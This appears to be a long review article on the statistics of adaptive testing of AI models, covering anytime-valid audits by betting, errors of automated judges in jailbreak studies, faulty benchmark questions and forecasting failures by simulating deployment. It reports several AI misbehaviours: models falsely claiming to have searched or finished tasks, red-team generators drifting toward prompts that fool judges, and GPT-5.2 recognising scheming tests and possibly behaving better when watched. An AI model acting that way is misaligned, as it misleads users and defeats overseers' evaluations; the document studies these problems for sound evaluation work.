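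On mathematics problems, guidance raised the failure rate about fourfold, but on StrategyQA the search that spread its questions across topics found fewer failures than unguided writing did. The rates also varied with the model that wrote the questions. The topic-based search found failures in 41.5% of StrategyQA questions when GPT-5 wrote them and in 26.3% when Gemma 3, a smaller model, wrote them. ProEval treats these percentages as measures of how well each search works and estimates average performance with the other procedure.

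That average covers only a benchmark's questions, so it describes actual use only if those questions resemble what users ask, in similar proportions.

An evaluator without a library of earlier results can divide the budget between estimating the average and searching for failures. In the example with three types of request, 300 requests drawn at random from actual use would estimate the 0.348% average with a standard error of about 0.34 points. That is still imprecise, but better than the 0.45 points from weighting all 1,000 adaptive tests, and it leaves 700 tests for the search.

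## What can be inferred when tests are chosen and stopped at will

An adaptive search may still be useful for answering a yes-or-no question, such as whether an assistant often fails on any sizeable group of requests, even though it is a poor way to estimate an average failure rate. Statisticians usually answer such questions with a hypothesis test. They start from a null hypothesis, for example that the assistant passes at least 90% of requests of a certain kind. They calculate a p-value, the chance of results at least as bad as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. If they reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is 5% or less, they will reject a true one at most 5% of the time.

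This limit holds only if testers decide how many tests to run before they see any results. A tester who checks the p-value every few tests and stops as soon as it drops below 5% has many chances to get a false alarm.

### Why ordinary p-values fail

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) measures how often repeated checking leads to false findings in simulated surveys about political candidates. The simulated voters chose at random, so no feature of a candidate affected their choices. An analyst who checked an ordinary p-value after every ten people, from the 100th to the 2,500th, found a false effect at some point in about 35% of 1,000 simulations. With a test designed for repeated checking, the figure stayed below 5%.

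With no limit on the number of tests, a false alarm is usually certain. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, call this "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Adaptive testers run the same risk when they stop at a target number of failures, as in the forecasting experiment that ended after 30 violations. They also choose each case based on earlier results. An ordinary p-value doesn't account for either practice.

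Some statisticians argue that Bayesian tests avoid the problem. Deng, Lu and Chen (2016) prove in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* that such tests stay valid under constant checking if the stopping rule is proper. But a claim such as "every group of requests passes" could be true of many different models. Ramdas and Wang object that the Bayesian limit on false alarms then holds only on average over the tester's prior beliefs about which of those models is the real one. A developer who doesn't share those beliefs has no reason to accept the result.

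Testing in sequence can take fewer trials than testing in one batch. The best fixed-size test needs 280 tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with a 5% error rate in each direction. In Ramdas and Wang's simulations, a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s needed about 139 on average.

### Two claims about an audit

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) works out what a tester can conclude while choosing cases freely and stopping at any time, often after only 10 to 50 cases. Such a tester cannot test a claim about the average pass rate. The paper instead proposes two null hypotheses, one about the model and one about the search.

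The model's null hypothesis is that no failing subgroup exists. A failing subgroup is a set of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of use and has a pass rate below a threshold *q*. If μ(*S*) is the share of use that belongs to subgroup *S*, and *V*(*S*) is the pass rate on it, the hypothesis is

*V*(*S*) ≥ *q* for every *S* with μ(*S*) ≥ ε

The claim is stricter than it sounds, because a subgroup can be any set of inputs, even one without a natural name. Suppose ε is 5%, *q* is 90%, and a model always fails the same 1% of requests and passes all the others. The claim is then false, because that 1% plus another 4% of requests form a group that passes only 80% of the time.

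The auditor's null hypothesis is that the tester's strategy will find a failing subgroup within *m* tests and pick only failing subgroups from then on. If the tester rejects this hypothesis, the model has passed this particular audit.

| Situation | Model's null hypothesis | Auditor's null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No failing subgroup exists | True | False |
| One exists and the search settles on failing subgroups | False | True |
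| One exists and the search misses it | False | False |

The two hypotheses are never both true, but both are false when the search misses a failing subgroup. Correctly rejecting the auditor's hypothesis is therefore no reason to accept the model's hypothesis, and a tester who accepts it on those grounds can pass a model that has a serious weakness.

### Testing by betting

Zhou and colleagues test both hypotheses by betting. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the idea to machine learning, using an imagined sceptic who bets on the results of a fairness audit as they come in.

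The tester starts with a stake of 1. Before each test, the tester picks a subgroup and bets that its pass rate is a specific figure below the threshold. After the test, the tester multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at the bet's pass rate, divided by the probability of that result at the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the bet is on 60%. A failure multiplies the stake by 40%/10%, which is 4, and a pass multiplies it by 60%/90%, which is two thirds.

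If the subgroup's pass rate is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the pass rate is higher, the tester loses on average. If it is 60%, the stake doubles on average with each test.

The tester starts with a stake of 1 and rejects the claim of robustness when the stake reaches 20, because if the claim is true, the chance of ever getting there is at most 1 in 20. If the chance were 10%, a gambler who always quit on reaching 20 would end up with at least 2 on average, which is impossible when every bet is fair or worse. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, limits false alarms to 5% no matter when the tester stops.

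| Test | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Stake | 4 | 16 | 10.7 | 7.1 | 28.4 | 19.0 |

After three failures and two passes, the stake is 28 and the tester can reject the claim. A third pass lowers the stake to 19, but the rejection stands because the 5% limit covers the chance of *ever* reaching 20. If the third pass had come before the third failure, the stake would have peaked at 19 and the tester would have had to keep testing. A tester who can stop at any time needs stronger evidence than one who fixes the number of cases in advance. An ordinary test fixed at six cases would have rejected the claim in either order, because a model that passes 90% of the time has only a 1.6% chance of three or more failures in six.

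Statisticians call a running stake of this kind an e-process. If the null hypothesis is true, its average value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops. *Generic E-Variables for Exact Sequential k-Sample Tests that allow for Optional Stopping* (2021) points out that the limit on false alarms holds even if nobody knows the stopping rule, or if the tester stops because the money runs out.

The tester can also switch subgroups at will. If the null hypothesis about the model is true, the next bet is fair or unfavorable to the tester, whichever qualifying subgroup it concerns. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) proves that error control holds under any rule for choosing the next source of data from past results. A good rule still makes the stake grow faster when the hypothesis is false. But the tester has to place each bet before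 seeing the result and count every result. Someone who left out the passes would reach a stake of 64 after three failures, even if the model had passed hundreds of tests.

A single stake that moves between categories can show that at least one of them fails, but not which one. To identify it, the tester can keep a separate stake for each category and raise the threshold in proportion to the number of categories, so with 12 categories each stake would have to reach 240. If the tester only needs to know that some category fails, *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) shows that combining the stakes can give an answer much sooner when many categories fail. This method requires a new result from every category at each step.

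### Choosing the size of the bet

A tester can find a failing subgroup and still lose money by betting on too low a pass rate. Suppose the subgroup's true pass rate is 80%, below the threshold of 90%. With the bet on 60%, the stake tends to shrink over time and has only about an even chance of ever reaching 20. With a bet on 80%, it would eventually reach 20, but this would take roughly 70 tests on average. If the true rate is 60%, the bet on 60% needs only about a dozen tests.

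One of Zhou and colleagues' methods removes the need to guess by adjusting the bet as results come in. Another is for searches that take a while to find anything. Thirty passes at the start would reduce the stake to about five millionths of its original size, and the tester could hardly recover from that. The method therefore divides the original stake into parts and starts betting them at different times. If a hundredth of the stake is first bet at test 31, that part has to grow 2,000-fold, which takes about 25 tests on a subgroup with a 60% pass rate.

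### The experiments

Zhou and colleagues first tried the methods on GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, using simulated results instead of a real model's answers. They assigned each question a chance of success based on its subject and level, and set the threshold at 85%. The chance of success always met the threshold in biology and physics. In chemistry, it was 25–40% in the version with the largest weakness, 60–77% in the version with the smallest, and 92–96% in a version with none. They ran 100 audits for each setting, with up to 250 questions per audit.

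The adaptive program was not given the subject labels. After each result, it retrained a small set of neural networks to predict from a question's wording whether the model would fail, then picked its next question from the 5% rated most likely to cause a failure. It detected the weakness far more often than two strategies fixed in advance, one of which sampled evenly across the known subjects and levels. Among the betting methods, the one that both adjusted its bets and spread their starting times had the highest power, which is the chance of detecting a weakness that exists.

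The quickest decisions took 15 to 25 questions, but the tester knew from the start which group was failing. The paper's statement that an audit can sometimes reach a conclusion with as few as 20 observations should therefore be read as applying to confirming a severe weakness in a known group. Finding the weakness usually takes more questions.

No method found a weakness when there was none. This wasn't a demanding test of the 5% limit, since chemistry was well above the threshold, but the limit follows from the mathematics, not from the simulation.

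The second experiment used real results from a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing or drug use, from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 fell below the 83% threshold. The adaptive program again had no category labels, yet it sampled the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often it was sampled was −0.84). The same betting method needed fewer cases than every other approach except a tester who knew the weak categories beforehand.

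### When passing an audit means something

In the GPQA experiment, models with the weakness in chemistry often passed audits that used the fixed strategies. These results contained no statistical error, since the models had passed those audits, but a reader could easily take them as proof of robustness.

The test for passing works like the test for failure with the bet reversed, except that it can't begin at once. A search that has found nothing in 39 tests might still find a failing subgroup on the 40th. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget *m* runs out, no valid test has a better chance of correctly passing a model than its permitted rate of false passes. From test *m* on, the tester bets that the pass rate is above the threshold. With a threshold of 90% and a bet on 95%, a pass multiplies the stake by 1.056 and a failure halves it, so the stake needs at least 56 passes to reach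 20. If *m* is 40, the model needs at least 95 tests to pass.

Another of their theorems gives a condition under which we can infer something about the model itself from a pass. Suppose the strategy is certain to settle on failing subgroups in the long run whenever one exists. Then, as the budget grows without limit, the search no longer misses failing subgroups, so passing the audit becomes equivalent to having none. Many strategies satisfy this condition, including sampling at random and training a model on the results to predict where failures occur.

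The theorem gives no guarantee for any particular budget. Suppose a failing subgroup makes up 5% of use and passes 60% of the time. In 40 random tests, a tester would see on average two cases from it and fewer than one failure, and would have a 13% chance of seeing no case from it. Random testing finds every failing subgroup eventually, but a pass after about 40 tests would tell us little. Zhou and colleagues suggest setting *m* according to the stakes, or to the number of requests a typical user might try, and they warn against general claims of robustness when the auditor is weak. Trying the search on a deliberately weakened model, as evaluators do with attacks on image classifiers, would show how often the search succeeds within the budget.

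### Where the cases have to come from

All these guarantees hold only if the chosen subgroup makes up at least a share ε of actual use and the tester draws cases from it at random, so that each kind of request appears as often as it does among users. Prompts that a generator writes freely are not drawn this way.

The assistant with three types of request fails about 0.35% of requests in actual use. Even a group that included every failed request and made up 5% of use would pass 93% of the time, so the claim of robustness is true for a threshold of 90% and a minimum size of 5%. But if a generator wrote only type C requests, which fail 60% of the time, the stake would reach 20 after five or six tests on average, and the tester would reject the claim. That would be a mistake, because type C makes up only 0.1% of use, which is below the 5% minimum for a subgroup.

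If the tester had set the minimum at 0.1%, the claim would have been false, and the same results would have been good evidence against it, provided the generated requests were typical of the type C requests users send. So the tester has to set the minimum size before the search begins. The minimum should depend on how much harm a failure would do.

This condition settles much of the disagreement about adaptive testing, at least for claims about ordinary use. If the cases come from actual use and the subgroup is large enough, a rejection is evidence of real weakness, no matter how hard the testers searched for it. If a generator wrote the cases, the same figures describe the generator's mix of prompts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that, with their own method, a failure found using generated data may belong to a subgroup smaller than ε, and that finding no failure means only that none turned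 up in the generator's version of the target population.

To meet the condition, CART could keep choosing risk categories as it does now, but it would have to draw a real request at random from the chosen category instead of generating a prompt. It could then no longer use prompts that nobody has sent.

### Searching first and confirming afterwards

A tester can search inventively for failures and still reach a valid conclusion by separating the search from the final test. The search can use any prompts and stop at any time, as long as it ends with a written description of the suspected category, such as questions that require adding up figures from several tables. Without changing that description, the tester then collects new requests from actual use that fit it and tests the model on those. Since the new requests played no part in the choice of category, regression to the mean can't exaggerate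 the result.

If the tester also fixes the number of fresh requests in advance, an ordinary p-value is valid again. With 30 requests, seven failures are enough to reject the claim that the category's pass rate is at least 90%. A category with a true pass rate of 60% would produce at least seven failures about 98% of the time, but one with a pass rate of 80% would do so only 39% of the time. If the search suggested ten categories, the tester would need a stricter significance level for each, for example 0.5% instead of 5%.

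Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested a version of this design called JANUS on Claude Haiku 4.5. The program takes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates with and without each one. It shuffles the labels to measure how large a difference chance alone can produce. It then retests any property that stands out, using a second set of examples, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

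In one test, the model had to find codes in linked tables. It failed 65% of the questions that needed three lookups to get from a project to its code, and 7.5% of those that needed one. The difference was 67 points in the first set of examples and 48 in the second, so the pattern was real but smaller than the search had indicated. In a sample from LongBench v2, a public test of reasoning about long documents, the difference for the most promising property fell from 36 points in the first set to 5 in the second.

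The second check reduced false reports without eliminating them. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the LongBench errors so that no pattern could be real, the search stage still selected a pattern in 23% of runs, and 8.5% of all runs ended with a confirmed one. An established statistical correction, followed by the same second check, lowered the rate of false confirmations to 1.4%. With only 55 to 80 examples in each set, the program also missed most real patterns of moderate size. It confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and the difference had to be at least 36 points for it to succeed in about 80% of simulations. Failure to confirm a pattern in such a small sample is therefore weak evidence that a category is safe.

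The suspected pattern can also be stated in plain language. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for changes in a model's behaviour after developers modified it. One language model read about 20 pairs of answers, from before and after the modification, and described a possible difference. Another then scored answers to new prompts for how well they fitted the description, without being told which version had written them. When the team gave a model a hidden persona, the method identified it in every run. After a narrow edit to a model's knowledge, an average of only 41 of 135 proposed differences passed the check on one set of prompts, so a report based on the search alone would have been mostly unconfirmed claims.

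Confirmation is harder when the category is rare. To collect 30 natural requests of type C, a developer would have to screen about 30,000 requests. The developer would probably use a classifier, and its mistakes would change what the sample contains. Before release, there may be no real requests to screen. The developer then has to use a substitute, such as requests to an earlier product, and the result applies to actual use only as far as the substitute resembles it.

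## Whether the failures found are real failures

New requests can confirm a suspected weakness only if the grader marks the answers correctly. In most adaptive tests the grader is another model, which sometimes fails a good answer or passes a bad one. The test generator also makes mistakes, and if it writes a question with no right answer, any response from the target will look like a failure.

### How false alarms add up

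Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how the judge's mistakes change a failure rate. If the true rate is α,

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of good answers it wrongly flags.

Suppose a model fails 1% of 10,000 tests, and the judge flags 90% of real failures (its TPR) and 5% of good answers (its FPR). It flags 90 of the 100 real failures and 495 of the 9,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is 5.85%, and about 85% of the recorded failures are good answers, even though the judge classified about 95% of all answers correctly.

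False alarms matter much less when a model often fails. If the true failure rate were 60%, as it is for type C requests, the same judge would report 56%, and fewer than 4% of the recorded failures would be false. As a search moves towards a real weakness, a larger share of the failures it records are real, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

A low failure rate on random tests also limits how many false alarms the judge can have raised. When Khairy and colleagues' program chose at random which kind of reasoning to test, the judge flagged 2.9% of the meeting assistants' answers, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 3% of the good ones. False alarms at that rate cannot explain all of the 7.1% flagged in the adaptive search, though the judge may have made more mistakes on the questions the search produced.

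Comparisons between models can be wrong even when the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half of their tests, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its good answers, which gives a measured failure rate of 60%. For the second system, those figures are 76% and 16%, and the measured rate is 46%. Such differences in judge errors occur in practice. The developers of one jailbreak found that their judges often marked a safe way of responding used by Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

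### When the search rewards flags

A generator is rewarded for whatever the judge flags, so it may concentrate on questions that confuse the judge. Suppose it can write two kinds of question. On the first, the target fails 5% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the good answers. On the second, the target never fails, but the judge wrongly flags 20% of its answers. The second kind is flagged more often, so the generator will come to write more of it. As the second kind grows from half of the tests to 90%, the pass rate falls from 87% to 81%, while the true failure rate also falls, from 2.5% to 0.5%. By then about 98% of the recorded failures are false.

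*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that people checked 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and rated only 1,437 of them, or 22%, as harmful. The replies came from five attack methods run on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. The people's standard was not especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its malicious code would not have run.

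The researchers then gave four other judges a set of these replies, half harmful and half harmless. The judges did little better than guessing. This was a harder test than an ordinary evaluation, because the first judge had already screened out the plain refusals. We also can't tell from this study how many harmful replies the first judge missed, since people looked only at the ones it flagged.

One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes small random changes to a request and keeps the reply that the judge rates most harmful. It tried up to 10,000 variations per request. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000 would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 safe replies. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed.

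Another attack feeds the judge's scores back into the search, so it could learn to fool the judge. The study has weaker evidence for this than for false alarms accumulating over many attempts. People did not rate the replies as more harmful as the attacks went on, but the judges' scores did not rise consistently either. We would expect them to rise if the attacks were learning to exploit the judges.

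Failures that the judge misses also distort the search. If the judge overlooks most failures in some category, the generator gets little reward there and moves on, and the category looks safe. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which concerns jailbreaks spread over a long conversation, points out that a wrong verdict partway through changes what the attacker tries next. An evaluator who later marks the saved conversations with a better judge can correct the verdicts, but cannot recover the tests the search would have run with accurate verdicts. This may partly explain why CART's failure rate for Kimi levelled off near 28% with one judge and 77% with another.

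### Faulty questions

Generated questions often come with an answer from the model that wrote them. Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked 80 questions that Gemini 3 Pro had written for ProEval and found that its answers were right for 72. On five of the other eight, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model being tested, gave the same wrong answer, which would count as a pass. It gave a different wrong answer on two and reached the right answer by faulty reasoning on the last. Huang and colleagues conclude that their reported failure rates are, if anything, too low.

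That conclusion depends on the target being weaker than the generator. A stronger target would more often be right where the generator is wrong, and the program would count those right answers as failures. With GPT-5 as the target, one version of the search recorded an 18.9% failure rate on StrategyQA-type questions. If 10% of those questions had a wrong reference answer and GPT-5 answered them all correctly, those answers would account for more than half of its recorded failures.

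Selecting questions that models fail raises the proportion with such faults, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) compared twelve models on medical questions and had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the official answers to 612 of them. Claude did not know how the twelve models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the official answer, examined every objection.

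| How the tested models did | Questions audited | Objections upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve answered correctly | 60 | 0 |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve answered incorrectly | 107 | 65 (61%) |

Only 19 of the last 65 had a wrong or outdated official answer. The rest were ambiguous or had another equally defensible answer. Because the audit relied on models, some of the objections it upheld may be mistakes those models share with the ones being checked. Removing all 125 faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points and hardly changed the ranking, so faults that make a list of failures unreliable may have little effect on a comparison over the whole test.

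Human reviewers found a similar concentration in programming problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that was not in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Three experts had already reviewed every problem when OpenAI built the benchmark.

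OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in July 2026 it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too. Some had tests so limited that an incomplete solution could pass, so faulty tests can hide failures as well as create them.

### Requests that break no rule

A judge may correctly report that a model complied with a request even when complying was not a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another how adult websites' paid subscriptions work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities and clearly would not for two. The other seven were borderline. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported a jailbreak success rate of over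 80% in this category as evidence that OpenAI's models did not follow the policy.

The 83% success rate after 50 plain attempts came from the same 160 prompts, so it is a poor measure of how unsafe the model is.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing down what counts as a failure before the search and checking each prompt against it. Without a written standard, it is unclear what it means for a judge to be accurate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely provide such a standard.

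### Checking a sample by hand

The most direct remedy is to have people review a random sample of both flagged and unflagged answers from every round. Suppose a judge flags 200 of the 1,000 answers in one round. Reviewers check 50 of the flagged answers and confirm 20 as failures. They also check 100 of the unflagged answers and find two failures. Scaling up gives about 80 real failures among the flagged answers and 16 among the rest. The estimated failure rate is therefore 9.6% rather than the judge's 20%, with a standard error of a little under two points. If the reviewers had checked only flagged answers, they would have missed about a sixth of the failures.

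This doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same in every round or for every model, because each round has its own sample. The result is the failure rate on that round's tests, to the extent that the reviewers are right. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers agreed with the outside reviewers on 95% of the 90 cases they checked.

When reviewing every round costs too much, evaluators can estimate the judge's error rates once and solve the earlier formula for the true rate:

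α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds confidence intervals. In the first example, it corrects 5.85% to (5.85 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 1%. If the evaluator had estimated the FPR at 4% instead of 5%, the result would have been 2.2%. An FPR estimated from 200 good answers would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is larger than the 1% failure rate, so the correction is least useful for models that rarely fail.

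It can also make a comparison worse. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge Qwen 2.5's and Gemma 3's responses to multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Mistral approved right answers more often than wrong ones by 38 percentage points for Qwen 2.5, but by only 9 points for Gemma 3. The table shows Gemma 3's apparent lead over Qwen 2.5 under each method.

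| Method | Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The correction put the wrong model ahead with high confidence when it used shared error rates, and was too imprecise to be useful with separate rates. PPI++ starts from the score that people gave a sample of the model's answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's marks on the whole test and on that sample. The adjustment shrinks when the judge is poor, so the estimate stays close to the human score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen. However,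 PPI++ still exaggerated Gemma 3's lead threefold.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor. The analysis does not cover adaptive testing, in which the questions change from round to round. Since new questions may change the judge's error rates, evaluators should also report them for each round.

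Adding judges is cheaper than human review, but a poor substitute for it. *AdversaBench* (2026) uses a panel of three judges, with another to break ties, because a single judge's verdicts don't show whether it is too strict or too lenient. Agreement on such a panel can be misleading when nearly all cases are failures. Two judges that each flag 95% of answers at random will agree about 90% of the time. *AdversaBench* recommends Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and would be zero for these two judges.

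Kappa doesn't detect mistakes that the judges share. On some requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, each judge would have done as well as usual on the replies that the other three got wrong, but one judge was right about only 17% of them.

### What a confirmed failure establishes

Once reviewers have checked both the question and the answer against a written standard, they know that the model, with particular settings, failed a valid test at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues call such a finding an "existence proof". The finding holds no matter how many false alarms the search also produced.

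One confirmed failure does not show how often the model would fail the same prompt, or whether it would fail others like it. To find out, evaluators still need to run the prompt repeatedly and test new, similar prompts.

A reply confirmed as harmful also doesn't always give an attacker anything useful. The reviewers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would have counted instructions that don't work as harmful, because they were judging whether the model tried to comply. To find out whether a reply could cause damage, an evaluator would need an expert to check whether the instructions are correct.

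## How often failures found by search occur in ordinary use

Reviewers can confirm that a failure is real without learning whether users encounter it. Tests made from past failures have been a poor guide to how often failures occur in ordinary use. Still, some failures found by search are common, at least in software, where compiler bugs found by fuzzers affect real programs about as much as bugs that users report.

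### Replaying real conversations with a new model

The most direct evidence about language models comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) compared forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates later observed. It used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

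Deployment simulation starts with a random sample of users' conversations with an existing model. The program cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks that reply for each kind of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or a false claim to have finished a task. Because the sample is random, the share of replies with a given fault forecasts its rate in use without reweighting. After the release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates. The sample leaves out business accounts, use through other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe only part of what the models do.

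The team finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before any of its members had looked at the outcomes. It registered a first set before the release in March 2026, replaced it in April after improving the simulation, and looked at the results the next day. The forecasts for earlier releases were retrospective.

The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a filtered set of real prompts that earlier models had answered badly. The set covers nine kinds of prohibited content.

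### Predicting which failures will become more common

The simplest forecast is whether a failure will become more or less common. In 13 cases, the failure's actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in seven.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Only four of the 13 cases come from the forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the rest are retrospective. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. A developer also can't know before a release which rates are about to change a lot. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation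 was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine.

The rates themselves are stronger evidence against the challenging prompts. The table gives figures for six kinds of content, first for GPT-5.2 and then for its successor, GPT-5.4.

| Kind of content | Challenging prompts failed | Failures per 100,000 replies in use | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 | 92.1 |
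| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 → 13.7 | 11.5 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |

GPT-5.4 failed the challenging prompts about graphic violence two and a half times as often as those about sexual content, but in ordinary use, prohibited sexual content was eight times as common as prohibited violence. The failure rate on challenging prompts was about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. GPT-5.4's failure rate on the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to 0.0%, but the rate of such failures in use hardly changed.

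Williams and colleagues tried to convert the scores anyway, by fitting a line for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the outcomes than the converted scores were in six of the nine categories. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team had corrected a mistake in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat the result as confirmation. Three models are also very few for fitting a line, and using more might give better conversions.

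### Where the simulation failed

The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast failure rates better than simply assuming that each failure stays as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favors a forecast of no change. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer in eight. For instance, false statements about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the simulation had forecast 198.

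The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a calculation while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would not change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three.

An error like this could arise because users' requests had changed or because the simulation did not reproduce ChatGPT closely enough. To separate the two causes, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which removes any change in requests. Most of the largest errors remained. Without the mismatch between the simulation and ChatGPT, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team attributes the mismatch mainly to differences in the software that generated the replies and says it has since fixed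 them.

The graders' false alarms could also raise both the forecast and the measured rate. If graders wrongly flagged one in 10,000 good replies, that would add 10 per 100,000 to each, as much as the whole measured rate for some categories. The forecast may therefore match the measured rate partly because both include the graders' mistakes.

Replaying conversations is harder when the model uses tools, because the results depend on files and websites that may have changed. The team replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with another model simulating the tools. A third model was then given a real session and a simulated one and asked to identify the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only network services, the error rate rose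 to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

### Whether models recognise a test

A test can also mislead when the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2. They had a separate copy of the model classify whole conversations as ordinary use or evaluation. They also had a monitor check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for "metagaming", or thoughts about how somebody is overseeing or scoring its work.

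| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% |
| Tests for gaming the score | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". In real use, its false alarms came largely from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

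When asked, the copy identified nearly all the mathematics problems as tests, but GPT-5.2 rarely considered this unprompted while solving them. The tests for scheming, in which a model has a chance to deceive the people in charge of it, are more worrying. In 26.8% of those, GPT-5.2's reasoning stated that it was probably in an evaluation, compared with 0.018% in real use. The monitors also judged that such thoughts influenced its decisions more often in these tests. A pass rate from them could be too high if the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

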